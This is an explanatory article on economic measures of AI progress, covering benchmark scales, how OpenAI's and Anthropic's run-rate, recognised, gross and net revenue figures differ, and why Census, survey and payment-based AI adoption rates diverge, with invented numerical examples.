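# Revenue, Adoption, Productivity and Consumer Surplus as Measures of AI Progress

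## What would it mean to measure AI progress in money?

Economic measures of artificial intelligence (AI) record what AI companies earn, how many people and firms use their products, how much those products add to a country's output, and how much users would lose without them. They supplement the older practice of scoring AI models on tests. Investors, central banks and forecasters follow the economic figures because they relate to real work and because dollars, unlike test scores, can be added up across industries. But the figures are hard to interpret, since payments depend on many things besides the quality of AI.

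AI progress has no natural unit. Researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and each benchmark covers a narrow range of skill and difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

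score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula fits the data just as well if one adds the same constant to every C and D, or stretches them all and shrinks the slopes to match, so the researchers had to choose a zero and a unit. They gave one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-5 scores about 2.65. The research group Epoch AI publishes an updated version with a different convention, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and there the same model scores about 150.

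An arbitrary zero doesn't matter for some purposes. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services on a similar scale, and the choice of origin and unit doesn't affect the index. But the choice of scale does affect how fast progress appears to be. Ho and colleagues compared their scale with the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. On their scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, which is linear growth. By their conversion, the same gain multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 every year, which is exponential growth. They also concede that no single number really captures capability. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

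### Inputs, capability and outcomes

Measures of AI fall into three kinds. Input measures track the resources that go into AI, such as computing power and investment in data centres. Capability measures track what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses or pays for it. Outcome measures track the economic results of people using the system.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the US Federal Reserve arrange public indicators in a similar order in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. Better capabilities and lower costs come first, then broad investment and adoption, then measurable changes in productivity and jobs. The three take this sequence from the history of general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies such as electricity that many industries use and that need complementary changes to produce benefits.

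These kinds of measure can overlap. A data centre is an input to AI, but the national accounts count its construction as investment, so AI can raise measured growth before any customer has used the building. Some benchmarks also have economic names. OpenAI's GDPval sets tasks from 44 occupations, and the Remote Labor Index reuses freelance projects for which clients had paid an average of $600. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on these tests to rise along with real usefulness. But the tests belong with the capability measures, because their tasks come as one-off, self-contained instructions, with no client to question and no company policy to keep in mind.

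### Four economic measures

Revenue is the money AI companies receive from their customers. Investors and forecasters use it to gauge how much buyers will pay for the product. Young companies usually quote run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year.

An adoption rate is the share of people or firms that report using AI within a stated period. Governments and central banks use it to measure how far AI has spread. The US Census Bureau surveys firms about their AI use over the previous two weeks. A firm that drafted one email with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that rebuilt its business around one. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) tells finance chiefs to look past seats and active users to "work accomplished", and to compare the value of that work with its cost. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how firms value this work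 because it sells the AI that does it, but its criticism of seat counts is fair.

Productivity figures start from gross domestic product (GDP). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, defines GDP in its *Glossary* (2016) as the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a period, minus the value of the goods and services used up in production. Subtracting these inputs prevents double counting. If a law firm buys an AI subscription, the subscription is an intermediate input, so GDP counts its cost only as part of the price of the firm's legal advice.

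Nominal GDP is measured in current prices. To get real GDP, statisticians divide nominal spending on each kind of product by a price index, or deflator, which turns money into a quantity. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that neither extra labour nor extra capital explains. Economists and central banks use both to judge whether a country is getting more from the same effort.

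Consumer surplus is the most a person would pay for a good minus its actual price. Economists use it to measure how much better off a product makes people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates it by asking people what payment they would accept to go without AI for a month. Consumer surplus can be large even when revenue is zero, and GDP mostly leaves it out. BEA does estimate a dollar value for a few services that nobody buys, chiefly the housing that owner-occupiers provide to themselves.

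### From capability to published statistic

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a "long causal chain" between a gain in capability and its effect on society. In his World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the chain into four stages and gives each its own measure: benchmarks for methods, uplift studies for products, surveys for early adoption and economic indicators for adaptation. A finer division makes it easier to see where the economic measures belong in the chain.

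| Link in the chain | What people measure there |
|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores |
| Release | Launch dates and list prices |
| Use | Adoption rates; consumer surplus |
| Payment | Revenue |
| Changed work | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI |
| Higher output | Productivity of firms and industries |
| Published statistic | Official GDP and productivity figures |

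Real cases can skip links in the chain. For example, a student can benefit from a free chatbot without paying for it, and a developer can change how its own staff work with a model it hasn't released.

The last link is slow and leaves out some value. BEA issues its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, revises it in each of the next two months, and revises it again in later years. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) shows that GDP, which equals domestic spending plus exports minus imports, can miss the value added by an American chip designer whose contractors manufacture abroad. If Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000, its design work has added $30,000. If an American data centre then buys the chip inside a server for $50,000, the accounts show $50,000 of domestic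 spending, $50,000 of imports and no export, for a net contribution of zero. Epoch AI estimates that this gap has made recent US growth look about 0.3 percentage points a year lower than it was.

### An invented example

Suppose translators in a small country sell 10,000 translations a year to households. Each takes two hours of a translator's time at $30 an hour, so the price is $60 and nominal output is $600,000. Other households translate 30,000 documents a year themselves, also at two hours each, and value their time at $15 an hour.

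A domestic developer now releases a model that halves the time translators and households need to translate a document. Translators pay $2 per document to use it. Households use it free, at first for 20,000 of their documents. Competition among translators pushes the price of a translation down to $32, which covers one hour of labour and the $2 fee. Customers buy as many translations as before.

The developer's revenue is 10,000 × $2, or $20,000. Nominal output of translation drops to 10,000 × $32, or $320,000, which includes the developer's fee because it is an intermediate input. Each paid translation saves $30 of labour for a $2 fee. Customers receive the remaining $28 as a lower price, for a total of $280,000. Free users save 20,000 hours valued at $15 each, or $300,000. Total consumer surplus from the model is $580,000.

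The developer might then change its prices without changing the model. It might halve its fee to $1 because of competition from a rival, while households start using the free version for all 30,000 documents. Or it might keep the $2 fee and start charging households $5 per document, which they pay because the hour saved is worth more than that to them.

| Situation | Developer's revenue | Nominal output | Consumer surplus from the model |
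|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | $0 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Model arrives | $20,000 | $320,000 | $580,000 |
| Fee halves, free use spreads | $10,000 | $310,000 | $740,000 |
| Households pay $5 instead | $120,000 | $420,000 | $480,000 |

Halving the fee lowers revenue and output but raises consumer surplus, and starting to charge households has the opposite effects. Capability is the same in both cases, although the developer's accounts would show a steep fall in revenue in the first and a steep rise in the second.

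Real output is unchanged. Translators still sell 10,000 translations, but they work 10,000 hours instead of 20,000, so their labour productivity has doubled. Statisticians will measure that doubling only if their deflator includes the fall in price from $60 to $32. Otherwise, they will record a rise in output per hour from $30 to $32, or about 7%. Soto and colleagues warn of this problem in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

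The effect on the whole economy depends on what the translators do with their 10,000 spare hours. If they find other work at $30 an hour, they add $300,000 of output elsewhere and the total comes to $620,000, slightly above where it began. If they find none, the total stays at $320,000. The surplus figure is $580,000 either way, because it doesn't count the translators' lost earnings.

### What payment can and cannot show

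The main reason to take payment seriously as a measure of AI progress is that buyers lose money when they overrate a product. A developer can tune a model to a benchmark more easily than it can persuade thousands of firms to keep renewing contracts for a product that doesn't work. Payment also covers messy tasks that benchmarks leave out. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. They read this growth as a sign that AI has become substantially more useful within months. They add that revenue, and the investment it attracts, pays for more computing power and so for better models, which makes revenue a predictor of future inputs as well as a measure of outcomes.

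Large and lasting revenue is hard to explain unless the product does something buyers want, but small revenue has many possible explanations. Rivals with equally good models can drive the price down towards the cost of running them. A law can reserve a job for licensed humans. People can also be slow to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose when OpenAI made ChatGPT switch between models automatically.

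The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, draws the riskier inference that AI models must lack the ability to do knowledge work because their revenue is so low. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Patel argues that firms would spend trillions on models that could really do this work, because an AI worker could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. He put revenue at "4 orders of magnitude off" and called slow diffusion (the spread of a technology among users and into ways of working) an excuse. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude even then, and revenue has more than tripled since, though knowledge workers' wages are still at least a hundred times larger.

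Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capability keeps advancing quickly, because they think the main obstacles are in organisations and laws, which better engineering cannot change. They cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Their main disagreement with Patel is over whether a capable enough system would get past such obstacles by itself. Patel, borrowing from the researcher Steven Byrnes, thinks it would, much as a skilled immigrant finds a place in a new economy without waiting for it to reorganise. Revenue that more than triples in eight months is in some tension with Narayanan's forecast that AI's transformative effects will take decades, though customers pay fairly early in the chain and he expects most of the delay to come after that.

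## How much do AI companies earn, and what does a revenue figure count?

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of the revenue that goes to specialised developers of leading AI models. You and Bye estimate that the two companies' combined run-rate revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024. It tripled that year and grew more than fourfold in 2025, and growth in 2026 has been faster still. OpenAI earned only $28 million in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, and first reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023.

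More recent figures come from Anthropic's filings to list its shares on the stock market and from press reports about OpenAI. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, took Anthropic's 31 October figure from its amended filing and calculated the figure for the end of September. OpenAI's figures for September and earlier years come from a Reuters story published by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

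| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | about $6 billion | about $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $20 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | above $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| End of September 2026 | almost $50 billion | about $71 billion | about $121 billion |
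| 31 October 2026 | – | about $81 billion | – |

Some rows don't quite add up because the reports round their numbers. The larger problems are that all of these figures are projections from a short period and that the two companies follow different rules about which sales to include.

### Run rate and recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company earned in a past period under accounting rules, which in the United States are the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). No such rules govern run-rate revenue, so each company defines its own. Most of Anthropic's customers pay either a subscription or a charge for each token, which is roughly part of a word. To calculate run-rate revenue, Anthropic multiplies its usage charges from the last 28 days by 13, then adds 12 times one month's subscription fees. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, and each period has four weekends,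 so the number of low-usage days doesn't vary.

The multiplication magnifies small changes. Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion in October. If the whole increase came from usage, customers spent only about $770 million more in the last 28 days of October than in the last 28 days of September. The run rate grew 14% in October, after growing less than 5% a month in August and September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons, and Anthropic warns that holidays can affect the figure. October may have been a rebound from the summer or the start of faster growth, and one month of data isn't enough to tell which.

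Anthropic also cautions that the number comes from internal data that no outsider has verified, and that it can include charges to customers later found to be breaking the company's usage policies. The company expects growth in its run rate to slow, possibly sharply.

Recognised revenue figures are firmer, although those for 2026 are still unaudited. Anthropic booked $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Before the amended filing, Bloomberg had reported $16.8 billion for the third quarter. Seven quarters earlier, quarterly revenue was $197 million, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

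Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $67.8 billion a year, less than the run rate of $71 billion on the quarter's last day and much less than the $81 billion a month later. The figures are consistent because the quarter's revenue reflects the average size of the business from July to September, while each run rate reflects its size on that date.

The gap widens with faster growth and with a longer accounting period. Suppose a company's sales grow steadily and multiply by a factor G over a year. The revenue it books in that year, as a share of its run rate at the end, is then

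(1 − 1/G) ÷ ln G,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a company that doubles in size, the share is 72%. For one that grows ninefold, as Anthropic's run rate did in 2025, it is 40%, which would mean about $3.6 billion of recognised revenue against a run rate of $9 billion. Anthropic actually booked nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, since its sales rose earlier in the year than this steady path assumes. The same gap persists in 2026: in the twelve months to the end of September the company booked about $35 billion, half of its run rate on the last day.

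Reports often mix recognised revenue with run rate. You and Bye write that Anthropic "grew its revenue from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025". The $9 billion is a run rate, but a reader could easily take it for the year's sales, which were about half that. To show how quickly the company has grown, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, compares Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025 with its July 2026 run rate of $65 billion. That comparison gives a fourteenfold increase, while the increase from the $9 billion run rate is sevenfold.

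Recognised revenue is slow to show a change in growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. Part of that 47% came from growth during the second quarter, because a company that expands quickly in May and June starts July well above its second-quarter average. Price cuts and discounts also reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so customers' use of the models grew faster than their payments.

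Most of the past year's growth seems to have come from customers Anthropic already had. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue rose twelvefold over the same year. New business also contributed, and the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. But a company's revenue can multiply even when the number of firms using its product barely changes.

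### Gross and net booking

Many firms buy AI models through a cloud platform they already use, such as Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure or Google Cloud. The customer pays the platform, which keeps a share and passes the rest to the developer. The developer then has to decide how much of the customer's payment to call revenue.

When an AI developer sells through a partner, the revenue it books depends on whether it is the principal in the sale or an agent. A principal is responsible for delivering the product. It books the customer's whole payment (gross) and records the partner's share as an expense. An agent helps someone else make a sale and books only the part of the payment it keeps (net). For example, when an airline sells a $500 ticket through a travel agent, the airline books $500 and the travel agent books only its commission.

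Anthropic regards itself as the principal and records gross revenue, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*. OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate and, for certain partner sales, records only its own share. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the test is who controls the customer relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivery. She added that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, and both methods comply with GAAP.

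Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, reported that when a customer bought $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, OpenAI counted its cut of 20 cents as revenue and Anthropic counted the full dollar. Reuters has since calculated that Anthropic pays its partners about 16% of such sales. Together these reports give the following split, although the terms vary between contracts.

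| For each $1 of tokens sold through a partner | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cloud partner keeps | $0.16 | $0.80 |
| Developer keeps | $0.84 | $0.20 |
| Developer books as revenue | $1.00 | $0.20 |

In the last row, Anthropic looks five times as large as OpenAI on the same sale. Of the 80-cent difference, 64 cents is extra money that Anthropic keeps, and 16 cents comes from its accounting. The choice of accounting method doesn't affect profit. Anthropic lists the partners' share under sales and marketing costs, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains, so it ends up with the same 84 cents as it would under net booking.

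The difference became a public dispute in April 2026, when Anthropic's run rate was near $30 billion and commentators were arguing over whether it had overtaken OpenAI. A person familiar with the numbers told Albergotti that the two methods differed by up to $8 billion. That was an estimate of how much OpenAI would add to its own run rate by booking gross, not how much Anthropic would lose by booking net. Sales through partners made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and deducting 16% of that half would reduce the total by 8%. Net booking would therefore have lowered Anthropic's $30 billion by about $2.4 billion, to between $27 billion and $28 billion. Albergotti concluded that Anthropic was gaining on OpenAI but had probably not passed it.

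By the summer, the reported figures were $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Axios found that accounting could not explain the whole $25 billion gap. According to its source, net booking would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%, which is consistent with the 8% above and would still leave Anthropic $19 billion to $21 billion ahead. This calculation adjusts only Anthropic's revenue. Counting OpenAI's revenue on a gross basis would close more of the gap, because OpenAI keeps so little of each partner sale.

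### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

An attempt to make that second adjustment led to the largest correction in the series. On 29 September 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI's run rate had reached almost $70 billion. Nine days later, the *Financial Times* put it at close to $50 billion. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) explained that the higher figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue for investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic.

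Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, collects conflicting accounts of who made the adjustment. The *Financial Times* attributed the figure to OpenAI's investors. The Information, a technology news site, traced it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief said the run rate had grown 70% since the end of June. Reuters had reported that OpenAI itself indicated the figure at an investor event, while a source told CNN it didn't come from the company.

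OpenAI's recognised revenue suggests that the lower run rate, $50 billion, is the one calculated on its usual basis. If the run rate grew 70% to reach $50 billion, it was about $29 billion at the end of June. That is close to OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, which annualises to $27 billion. Growing 70% to reach $70 billion would require a starting run rate of about $41 billion, roughly 50% more than the annualised second-quarter revenue.

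The $40 billion reported in August has a smaller flaw. According to Dina, it included money OpenAI received when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models on Azure, an arrangement that ended around April. The combined August total of $105 billion therefore includes some revenue that had already stopped. The amount was probably modest, since steady growth from $29 billion to $50 billion would have reached about $38 billion by mid-August, close to the reported figure.

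With these corrections, estimates of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI at the end of September vary widely. On a net basis, Anthropic's $71 billion falls to between $64 billion and $67 billion, $14 billion to $17 billion more than OpenAI. On a gross basis, OpenAI might be at almost $70 billion, which would nearly eliminate the lead. The gross comparison is shaky because it adds $20 billion to OpenAI's revenue, two and a half times the adjustment that Albergotti reported in April. Gross revenue is the better guide to what users will pay for AI, while net revenue better reflects what a developer has left for computing power and research.

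### Counting the whole sector

Adding up the revenue of every AI company would overstate what customers spend, because the companies buy from each other. Suppose a law firm pays a software company $100 for an AI legal assistant. The software company spends $50 of this on tokens from a model developer, which it buys through a cloud platform. The platform keeps an $8 commission and passes $42 to the developer, which pays the platform $20 for the computers that run the model.

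| Company | Revenue it reports | What it pays the others | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Model developer (gross booking) | $50 | $28 | $22 |
| Cloud platform | $28 | $0 | $28 |
| Total | $178 | $78 | $100 |

The three companies report $178 in revenue between them, but the law firm spent only $100. If the developer booked its revenue net, the total would fall only to $170, leaving most of the double counting in place. The double counting can be removed as it is in GDP, either by subtracting what each company buys from the other two from its revenue or by counting only the final sale.

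The research firm Exponential View has calculated total generative AI revenue with this double counting removed. The total was running at about $175 billion a year in June 2026 and approaching $200 billion by late August, according to You and Bye. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had a combined run rate of a little over $80 billion in June, somewhat less than half of the total. Every other company that mainly develops models, including the Chinese laboratories and France's Mistral, was earning less than $1 billion a year when last reported. Most of the remaining revenue must therefore go to companies with other lines of business, such as the cloud platforms, and to firms that build software on other companies' models.

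Any such total is an estimate, because removing the double counting requires knowing who sells what to whom, and companies publish little of this. Ehsan notes, for example, that Amazon does not disclose how much of its cloud revenue comes from Anthropic. A wrong estimate of one of these large flows could change the total by billions of dollars.

Sector totals are also hard to calculate when AI has no price of its own. A search engine can use a language model to answer queries and earn money from the advertisements beside the answers. An advertising company can use AI to choose which advertisement each person sees. A maker of office software can add an assistant to a package that customers already buy, with or without raising the price. In each case the AI may bring in a lot of money, but the accounts record it as sales of advertising or software. An analyst can leave these sales out, which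 understates AI's earnings, or use judgement to assign a share of them to AI.

### Sales and capital spending

People who want to show how large AI has become often cite capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. This spending reflects what companies expect, because a company that builds a data centre is paying for capacity it hopes to sell over many years. Sales show what customers pay for the work models do now, and customers who buy tokens can stop paying if the results disappoint.

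Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The company has mostly rented its computers, so its suppliers record the cost of building them, and Anthropic records the rent as an operating cost. In the second quarter it spent $5.6 billion on computing and earned $11.6 billion from customers. At the end of 2025 its revenue had covered only about 70% of its computing bill.

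Anthropic's expectations are easier to see in its contracts for future capacity. These came to $900.9 billion in the November filing, nearly all of it for computing and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is 87% of October's $81 billion run rate. The company expects a total of $451.6 billion to fall due by the end of 2030. That averages about $117 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030, well above the October run rate, so the contracts make sense only if sales keep growing.

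Anthropic can't easily back out of its computing contracts if demand falls short of expectations. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which is non-cancellable. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers have made no such commitment and can leave at any time. Expectations can also turn out too low. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term ones. This spending was the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million, and it suggests that the company had reserved less capacity than it needed.

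The suppliers' spending is not fully independent evidence of demand, because some suppliers also finance their customer. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Ehsan points out that some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud revenue, so it is hard to know how much of this demand would exist without the investment. The stakes also affect the owners' profits. Amazon's second-quarter net income included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from a rise in the value of its stake in Anthropic. That gain was more than three times the revenue Anthropic had booked in the first half of the year.

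## How many people and firms use AI, and what does an adoption rate show?

Surveys and payment records count the people and firms using AI more directly than revenue figures do, but their results differ widely. In 2026, estimates of the share of firms using AI ranged from under 20% to nearly 90%. Most of the difference comes from whom researchers count, what they ask and how long a period they ask about.

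### Asking firms

The official US figure comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The bureau then began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and bookkeeping, and the share jumped to about 18%. Firms can't have changed much in a few weeks, so the new wording probably explains most of the jump.

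The old wording made demand look weak. Shortly before the change appeared in the published data, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* weighted the survey by employment, put the rate at 11% after a fall of one percentage point, and called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". That fall was a poor guide to the following year, when use among firms with at least 250 employees, as measured by the broader question, rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October. The two series aren't comparable, so they can't show whether use in production really fell in 2025.

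Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the adoption rate across firms of all sizes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Firms' plans have predicted this growth fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). October's rate was slightly higher.

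The series may now have a second break. An executive order led the bureau to start asking firms on 19 October 2026 whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. A manager who uses an ordinary chatbot might take the new term to mean something more advanced and answer no.

### Asking workers

Surveys of people give higher rates. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. They ask those with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that the share answering yes rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Among all adults surveyed,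 the share using generative AI at work or outside it was 45% in August 2024 and 55% a year later.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, copied the work question word for word. They recruited respondents through a different company, included people over 65, and weighted the answers to match the working population on characteristics such as age and education. In December 2024 they found that 30.1% of workers used generative AI, close to the 31.0% found by Bick and colleagues. A year later, Hartley and colleagues found a rate in the mid-to-high 30s and a slight decline, while Bick and colleagues found 40.7% and continued growth. An earlier draft of the Hartley paper put the rate for March 2025 at 43.2%, but the current version puts it at about 30%. Because estimates differ this much between surveys, and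 between drafts of the same paper, a change of two or three points in one survey is weak evidence of a change in use.

An adoption rate also depends on the time period it covers. The pollster Gallup asked 23,717 US employees in February 2026 how often they used AI at work. Half used it at all, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* notes that the 50% includes anyone who used AI in some form over a year.

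Measuring use by household instead of by person also raises the adoption rate. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans had used AI by June 2025, based on a Census survey that asked whether anyone in the household had used it in the past two months. Two parents who hadn't used AI could therefore be counted as users if their teenager had used it for homework.

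### Counting payments

Payment records don't depend on memory. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product or service during the month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of Ramp's customers met that definition in October 2026.

In March 2026, Ramp's index put AI adoption among businesses at 50.4%, while the Census Bureau put it at 18.9%. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) attributes part of the gap to Ramp's customers being more "tech-forward" than typical firms. It also notes that payment data miss free tools and employees' personal accounts, which would make the true gap larger. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the index misses AI features inside other software. Both publications still describe the index as a share of all US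 businesses, but a sample of one company's customers can't support that claim.

The mix of industries among Ramp's customers doesn't explain the gap. Even the lowest rate among the seven sectors in Ramp's report, 28% in accommodation and food services, was well above the Census rate for the whole economy. Either Ramp's customers are more likely to use AI than other firms in their industries, or firms under-report their use to the Census Bureau. Ramp favoured the second explanation in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The jump in the Census rate after the bureau broadened its question supports Ramp's view, but most of the gap remained.

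| Series | Who counts | What counts as use | Weighting | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Each firm counts once | 24.6% (October 2026) |
| Bick and colleagues | Workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for their job, no period stated | Represents US adults of that age | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Hartley and colleagues | Workers aged 18 and over | Same question | Matched to the US working population | Mid-to-high 30s (end of 2025) |
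| Ramp | Ramp's business customers | A payment for AI during the month | Covers only Ramp's customers | 56.8% (October 2026) |

Surveys of senior staff or people at large organisations produce the highest adoption rates for firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The consulting firm McKinsey found a rate of nearly nine in ten when it surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, so the result doesn't describe typical firms.

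### One economy, five rates

Suppose an economy has 90 small firms with 10 workers each and 10 large firms with 110 workers each, or 2,000 workers in all. Managers at 10 of the small firms and 5 of the large ones report that their firm uses AI. These 15 firms employ 650 workers, of whom 390 use AI. Managers at the other 85 firms report no use, but 450 of the 1,350 workers at those firms use free chatbots for their jobs, including at least one at each firm. Everyone works 40 hours a week, and each user works with AI for 6 of those hours.

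| What the researcher measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms whose managers report AI use | 15% |
| Share of workers employed at those firms | 32.5% |
| Workers who use AI | 42% |
| Firms where at least one worker uses AI | 100% |
| Work hours that involve AI | 6.3% |

The real figures for the end of 2025 look similar. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The second figure, called an employment-weighted rate, is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. It counts a firm with 1,000 employees a hundred times as much as a firm with 10.

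In the same months, about 41% of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their jobs. That is a larger share than worked at firms that reported using AI. The worker survey includes some people a business survey misses, such as government employees, but the gap also suggests that many employees use AI without their managers knowing or thinking to report it. Weighting by employment doesn't reconcile every survey, since the Federal Reserve cites an executive survey with an employment-weighted rate of 78%, more than twice the Census figure.

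### How much people use it

Adoption rates count light and heavy users alike, and many are light users. In a survey of workers who use AI in their jobs, the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that, in the last week, 24% had used it every day and 30% hadn't used it at all.

Bick and colleagues measure intensity of use by asking people who used generative AI in the past week how many days they used it and for how long. An early paper from their survey estimated that AI assisted between 1% and 5% of all US work hours in late 2024. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports the shares from their current series, which are 4.1% for that period and 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026. Since 39.2% of workers had used AI in the past week, the 6.3% is roughly 16% of those users' hours, or six to seven hours in a 40-hour week. That is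 plausible compared with the five hours that the median user reported in Hartley and colleagues' survey, though the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey average only 1.5 hours.

Workers also estimate that AI saves them 2.2% of all work hours, or about 21 minutes for each hour of assisted work. People can't easily judge how long a task would have taken without AI, so this estimate is less reliable than the hours of use they report.

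Most users apply AI to only part of their work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption is widespread but shallow across occupations and tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

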